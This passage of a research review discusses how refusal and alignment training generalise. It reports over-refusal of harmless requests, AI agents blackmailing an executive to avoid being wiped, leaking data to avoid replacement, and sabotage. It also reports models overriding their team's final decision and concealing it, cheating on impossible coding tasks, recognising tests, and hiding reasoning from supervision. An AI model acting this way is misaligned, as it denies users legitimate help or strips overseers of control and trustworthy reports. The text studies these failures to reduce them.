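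In other runs, Kim and Kim changed the form of all 256 refusals. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (XSTest and OKTest) and with the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct.

| Form of the training refusals | XSTest, harmless | OKTest, harmless | MaliciousInstruct, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% |
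| Reasons, then stock sentence | 60% | 54% | 4% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 44% | 2% |
| One of 15 opening sentences, then reasons | 55% | 55% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 46% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 72% | 5% |

A friendly opening did almost as much harm as an apology, so the problem isn't only that the stock sentence expresses refusal. In the training data, "Thank you for asking!" was always followed by reasons to decline. Once a model has learned this sequence, its first word in effect commits it to refusing before it has written anything about the request. Placing the stock sentence last, or varying it, makes this early commitment harder to learn.

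Reasons that name the requested act probably help because they link the refusal to what is wrong with the request. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained with stock sentences apologised and warned about harm. The model trained on reasons alone began "Blowing up a balloon can be a fun and easy activity" and gave instructions.

Kim and Kim used another language model to judge the responses, which was necessary because a model trained on reasons alone may refuse without any of the usual phrases. The trained models' scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly depended on the form of the refusals. Training on reasons did make the models slightly less safe. For Mistral-7B, compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose from 0% with stock sentences to 6% with reasons only and 8% with reasons that named the act.

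### Separating harmful requests from lookalikes first

A model may also represent a harmful request and its harmless lookalike so similarly that training on one changes its response to the other. Lu, Xu and colleagues measured this in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) using K, a factor from Ren and Sutherland's analysis that represents how much two examples depend on the same weights. K between harmful requests and their lookalikes was high before refusal training and stayed about as high throughout. In their runs, refusal rates for both kinds of request rose together during training.

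In a simplified model of this effect, the decision to refuse is a single logit that starts at −4 for every request, which is about a 2% chance of refusing. Training raises the logit by 6 for harmful requests, and for any other request by 6 times its similarity to the harmful ones. The similarities below are illustrative.

| Request | Similarity | Logit after training | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
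| Harmful | 1.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Lookalike | 0.8 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | −2.8 | 6% |
| Lookalike, after separation | 0.3 | −2.2 | 10% |

Lu and colleagues aimed for the result in the last row. They added a contrastive stage before refusal training, using 250 lookalike requests from XSTest and 500 harmful ones. The loss at a middle layer of the network made representations of the same kind of request more similar and representations of different kinds less similar, with the most weight on the pairs that were hardest to tell apart. The layers after that one stayed frozen. They then did ordinary refusal training on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals. As a control, they put the same 250 lookalikes into ordinary refusal training.

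XSTest can't measure transfer in this experiment because its prompts were in the training data. The table shows two of the other benchmarks. PHTest is another collection of machine-written harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The last column covers 938 harmful prompts.

| Model | Training | OR-Bench: refused | PHTest: refused | Harmful prompts: safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal training | 66% | 20% | 95% |
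| Qwen2.5-7B | Lookalikes added | 47% | 17% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Contrastive stage first | 29% | 9% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal training | 41% | 15% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B | Lookalikes added | 41% | 15% | 91% |
| Llama-3-8B | Contrastive stage first | 15% | 10% | 91% |

The contrastive stage greatly reduced false refusals on new lookalikes, with little loss of safety. Adding the same lookalikes to ordinary training did not improve Llama's results on these two benchmarks, although Xue and colleagues had seen a large improvement with 248 examples. The most obvious difference is that Xue and colleagues' examples were matched to the harmful requests in training, while the XSTest prompts were not.

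The method also affects other abilities. Llama's accuracy dropped from 45% to 39% on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, and a judge model preferred its answers to those of the ordinarily trained version 46% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B also lost three points on OpenBookQA but gained eight on the harder part of ARC.

### How much of the norm the models have learned

These experiments show models refusing for the wrong reasons, but they are also evidence that models learn part of the norm. Llama 2 fully refused 99.5% of the harmful XSTest questions and 38% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4 fully refused 97.5% of the harmful questions and 6.4% of the harmless ones. Many of the harmless questions differ from a harmful one by only a few words, so a model that reacted to "kill" alone would refuse both or neither. Reacting to longer phrases, such as "kill a person", could explain some of the gap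 in refusal rates. That explanation is less plausible for GPT-4, which made few mistakes in either direction across ten types of question.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* supports the same conclusion. It reports that a model may refuse a harmless request even when its internal representation at the end of the instruction marks the request as harmless. If so, some false refusals happen because other cues also trigger refusal, even in a model that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. This would fit Llama 2's refusals about video games and explain why just dropping a stock sentence can remove many false refusals.

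Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often a model refused harmful prompts and how often it refused harmless ones. Many of the models may therefore differ mainly in how suspicious a request must look before they refuse it. The March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo refused 57.4% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. A later version refused 12.7% of them, but only 62% of the harmful prompts. The GPT-4 models refused few of the harmless prompts and many more of the harmful ones, so a developer can improve on this trade-off.

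By 2025, developers were reporting very good figures for their own models. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 gives harmless responses to 98.76% of requests that break the company's rules and refuses 0.08% of benign ones. The trade-off persists in specialised areas, though. Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity-related coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones.

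The largest remaining problem is in biology. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign research prompts in 91.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%. The test used only 12 benign prompts with five trials each, so the exact rates are uncertain. Some refusals may also come from separate classifiers that developers use to block requests, rather than from what the models learned. Anthropic says the classifiers protecting Claude Fable 5.1 will continue to block some benign uses.

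## Training on the test scenario compared with teaching reasons

In Kim and Kim's experiments, models trained to explain their refusals answered more harmless requests than models trained to open with a stock apology. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a similar benefit in agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. They wanted to stop agents from harming people in pursuit of a goal.

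The harmful behaviour first appeared in a fictional test. A model works as a company's email agent and has a goal such as serving American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is about to wipe it, and that Kyle, who is in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The model can accept being wiped or threaten to expose the affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

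Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to the safety training of the Claude 4 models, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools and did not carry over well to working as an agent. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, so it may have tied part of the norm to a character named Claude.

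### Near-copies of the test

To close the gap, the researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test. In each one, an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival system. The model responded to these scenarios, and a judge model discarded every response in which the AI took the unethical option. Supervised fine-tuning then raised the probability of the remaining responses. This training penalised nothing, because the loss did not include the discarded responses. Kutasov and colleagues write that reinforcement learning on the same scenarios had similar effects, but give no figures.

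For a second version, the researchers gave the model instructions while it wrote its responses, then removed them before training. The most effective instructions asked the model to admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The resulting responses discussed the AI's ethical obligations at greater length.

In a third dataset, called "difficult advice", the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each kind of training, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

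| Supervised training on | Size in tokens | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | – | 22% |
| Near-copies, bad responses filtered out | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same method, more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, without the final rewriting of responses | not given | 19% |

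(The rate for difficult advice follows from the researchers' statement that the rewriting reduced misbehaviour 19-fold. Their summary gives it as zero.)

Surprisingly, 10,000 examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation removed only a third of the bad behaviour. One likely reason is that the model had written the examples itself. Supervised training pushes up a token of probability p with strength 1 − p, so it changes little when the model was already likely to write that token. Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of test runs, and the filter mostly kept more responses of that kind. With the added instructions, the model wrote responses it was less likely to write without them, so training had more to change.

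The drop from 15% to 3% also doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The second set contained new responses, written under instructions that favoured particular values, and the first set already included some reasons. In one response from the first set, the AI declines to sabotage a competitor because this "would compromise my integrity". In a sample from the second set, the AI works through its obligations, calls the company's decision criteria flawed and plans to object through proper channels. The experiment therefore compared brief reasons with fuller ones that recommend a particular way of acting. The reasons appeared in the visible response because the researchers had turned off the model's separate private reasoning.

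### Advice about someone else's dilemma

In the difficult-advice data, a user has a reasonable goal that they could achieve by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defences to act on more than 10% of the network without human approval, because attackers exploit the wait for approval. The assistant declines to name a new threshold. It asks what caused an earlier accident in which an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up human approval.

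No AI in this data faces its own shutdown, so the improvement on the blackmail test is real transfer. It isn't completely blind transfer, though, because the pipeline that produced the data started from a summary of the researchers' worry that a model might take extreme action to advance its interests.

In the last and most important step of the pipeline, Claude read each response alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and act, and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this step, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than with no further training. Rewriting the users' questions made little difference.

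This result complicates the claim that reasons matter more than actions. A first draft of advice on a hard question usually contains reasons too, and the researchers had already prompted for responses in line with the constitution. Rewriting the drafts may have improved the explanations, the recommended actions or both, and the experiment can't separate these effects. It shows that imitating thoughtful-sounding advice isn't enough.

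The published excerpts suggest that the model applied the advice to its own situation. Before the training, a model called blackmail an ethical grey area and went ahead with it because being wiped would end its service to American interests. After the training, a model compared five options, including telling others about the affair and raising legitimate concerns about the timing. It decided to comply because the company's leaders had the right to change direction. These are single examples, so they illustrate the change but can't be used to measure it.

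### Lower scores on the test, no gain elsewhere

Anthropic also has a broader automated assessment that audits a model for many kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on near-copies reduced misbehaviour on the blackmail-style tests but not on this held-out assessment. The model trained on difficult advice did better on an older version of the assessment than the models trained on near-copies. In terms of the four tests, the near-copy training worked on close variants of the training scenarios, but there was no sign that it worked on new breaches.

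They consider this kind of training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect and does little to fix it. Similarly, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) report in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* that penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can remove the wording without removing the behaviour.

The comparison suggests that a lack of reasons does not explain why the near-copies failed. The assessment covered one model trained on about 30 million tokens of near-copies and another trained on about 85 million. The larger set appears to be the one with fuller ethical reasoning, which had reduced misbehaviour on the original tests to about 1%. If so, good reasons were not enough when every example resembled the same test. The advice data combined reasons with a wider range of situations, and no experiment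 here varied the two separately on the held-out assessment.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero after training on near-copies of the test scenario. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had no such training. Those models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison. Anthropic also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score means little, because its training also included near-copies.

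### Reading about the principles first

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate dropped from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The advantage remained after further reinforcement learning.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied this approach more systematically in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave. In model spec midtraining, developers train a model on many synthetic documents discussing its spec, after general pre-training but before training it on examples of the intended behaviour. The aim is to influence which rule the model infers from those examples.

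The researchers' clearest experiment used training chats that expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. The researchers wrote a spec for each of the two wider values and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents about each spec. Both copies then received the same cheese training.

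The copy trained on documents about affordability then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other copy endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the cheese examples were identical, the documents must account for the difference. A list of examples fits many rules, and at least in this simple case the documents determined which one the model learned. The examples also contributed, since models trained on the documents but not on the cheese examples showed the values less consistently.

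Li and colleagues then used tests in which an email agent learns that it may be replaced and can prevent this, for example by leaking company data. The training examples were short conversations without tools. In the table, "examples with reasoning" means supervised training in which the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | Before | Examples with reasoning | Documents, then examples |
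|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples alone nearly matched the combined result. But the documents were closer in subject to the test than the examples, because the spec dealt directly with self-preservation, including how fear of termination can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B also reached almost zero without the documents, so for that model the documents mainly reduced the number of examples needed.

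A further experiment tested whether reasons do more than detailed rules. It compared three versions of a spec containing the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind each rule, and the third expanded the rules into many subrules, about as long in total as the explanations. Explanations and subrules both reduced misbehaviour, but explanations worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. On Qwen2.5-32B this occurred 20% of the time with only the rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3-32B the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

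### A few examples can outweigh the documents

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested this approach outside Anthropic and found it fragile. Their models chose crews for fictional trading ships. The researchers trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 crew choices. In the basic version, the charter and the profit motive favoured the same crew every time. In another version, they replaced 164 of the choices (2%) with ones that went against the documents.

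The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, followed the motive from its documents when the two motives favoured different crews.

| Documents about | All training choices fit both motives | 2% of choices go against the documents |
|---|---|---|
| The charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The first column confirms the main lesson of the cheese experiment. The result in the second column is less surprising than the small percentage makes it seem, because the other 98% of the choices fit both motives equally well and so gave the model no information about which to prefer. Every informative example contradicted the documents. Xue and colleagues' small set of matched harmless examples also had a large effect, probably for a similar reason.

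The charter-trained model still endorsed the charter in conversation after it had mostly stopped following it. This is more worrying, because a developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

The documents also had a limited effect on rules that the later examples never demonstrated. In another experiment, the examples illustrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a control model trained on unrelated documents. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced stories of dispatchers obeying the two clauses with general descriptions of the clauses.

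The method of later training also mattered. With supervised training, reading about the charter raised charter-following in a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model by 34 points over the control. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Baines and colleagues followed published versions of the method and acknowledge that leading companies may use better ones.

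### Rewards for good conduct in health

Despite the weak result with reinforcement learning, an OpenAI study found that rewards can teach the principle as well as the behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about serious risks. Each conversation came with a rubric listing what a good response should do and avoid. In one health conversation, a blogger can't find a study that the assistant cited earlier and asks about it. The rubric rewards a clear retraction and lists inventing citations as a failure.

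The strictest test of transfer replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with health conversations of this kind. A comparison model received only ordinary data, with the same amount of computing. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. Fourteen of the improvements and one decline were statistically significant. The score for avoiding cheating on coding tasks designed to be impossible rose from 0.14 to 0.40, and the score for avoiding deception in written reasoning rose from 0.60 to 0.66.

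A control run showed that the improvement came from the rewards rather than the subject matter. It used conversations from all twelve subjects in the study, including health, law and engineering. Rewarding general helpfulness and following instructions did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative tests, whereas the original rewards, applied to the same conversations, significantly improved results on seven.

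So a model can generalise from rewards without reading an explanation of the principle behind them. Reasons may still have played a part, because some rubrics credit a response for stating the remaining risk or separating strong evidence from weak, so the model could earn reward by explaining itself. Unlike with Anthropic's advice data, the model had to find such responses itself, guided only by a score.

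The reward in the dispatcher experiment did not favour the charter over the profit motive, because both always earned the same score. OpenAI's rubrics distinguished honest answers from merely pleasing ones, so the reward favoured honesty, the intended norm. That may explain why reinforcement learning worked so much better with those rubrics.

Kutasov and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same general kind. They took reinforcement-learning tasks that trained a model to handle harmful chat requests, then added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. With these additions, the model improved somewhat faster on the blackmail-style tests, although no training task required it to act as an agent.

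OpenAI's training also made models refuse more often. For a version trained on all twelve subjects, the refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, where refusing is sometimes right, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. The extra refusals can't explain most of the improvement, since scores also rose on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only prompts that both models had answered.

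### The missing penalty-only run

None of these experiments trains a model only by penalising bad behaviour. Anthropic's main comparisons used supervised training on good responses. OpenAI penalised bad responses and rewarded good ones, so the gains could come from either.

An informal experiment in Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* comes closest to separating them. Researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on responses to difficult requests for advice, much as Anthropic had done. The model improved on all four safety tests, which included email agents facing replacement and conversations with a simulated patient whose delusions grow. The researchers then tried a variant of DPO that also penalised a rejected response to each request. This sometimes worked slightly better than supervised training, but not consistently. Ordinary DPO had worked worse,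 because it mostly made the rejected responses extremely improbable instead of making the good ones more likely.

The penalty therefore added much less than it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on harmful questions. The choice of rejected responses may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues penalised plainly harmful answers, while the Google DeepMind team penalised answers that lacked a desired trait. The supervised training may also have left less for the penalty to improve.

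The same project shows that good examples can teach too broad a habit, even without any penalty. The team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, and in every training example it was appropriate to ask. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even on "What is 1+1?". As with false refusals, the data may have needed similar questions that called for a plain answer. Kutasov and colleagues don't report testing whether their training makes agents hesitate over legitimate tasks.

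### Doubts about the tests

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested their own models, and usually built the training data and some of the tests themselves. Outsiders can't repeat the work on Claude or OpenAI's models because they don't have access to the training data or the unfinished models.

Models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with 16 tests based on real user conversations, which look less artificial. The model trained on all twelve subjects beat the comparison model on 14 of them. Its average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 tests. The benefit therefore extends beyond obvious tests, but recognition may account for part of the larger overall gain. The 16 tests also differ from the others in subject, which could help explain the gap.

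Models that no longer blackmail anyone have continued to fail in new scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed agents in a fictional AI company whose team planned to remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The agent had already objected, and the team had made a final decision to go ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the work without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 5. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those 19.

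These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers had searched for a scenario that produced failures and refined it mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, so it could behave differently in real work. Whenever a Claude model intervened, it told the team. The Claude models therefore followed a norm of openness in this new situation, even when they broke the norm against overriding the people in charge.
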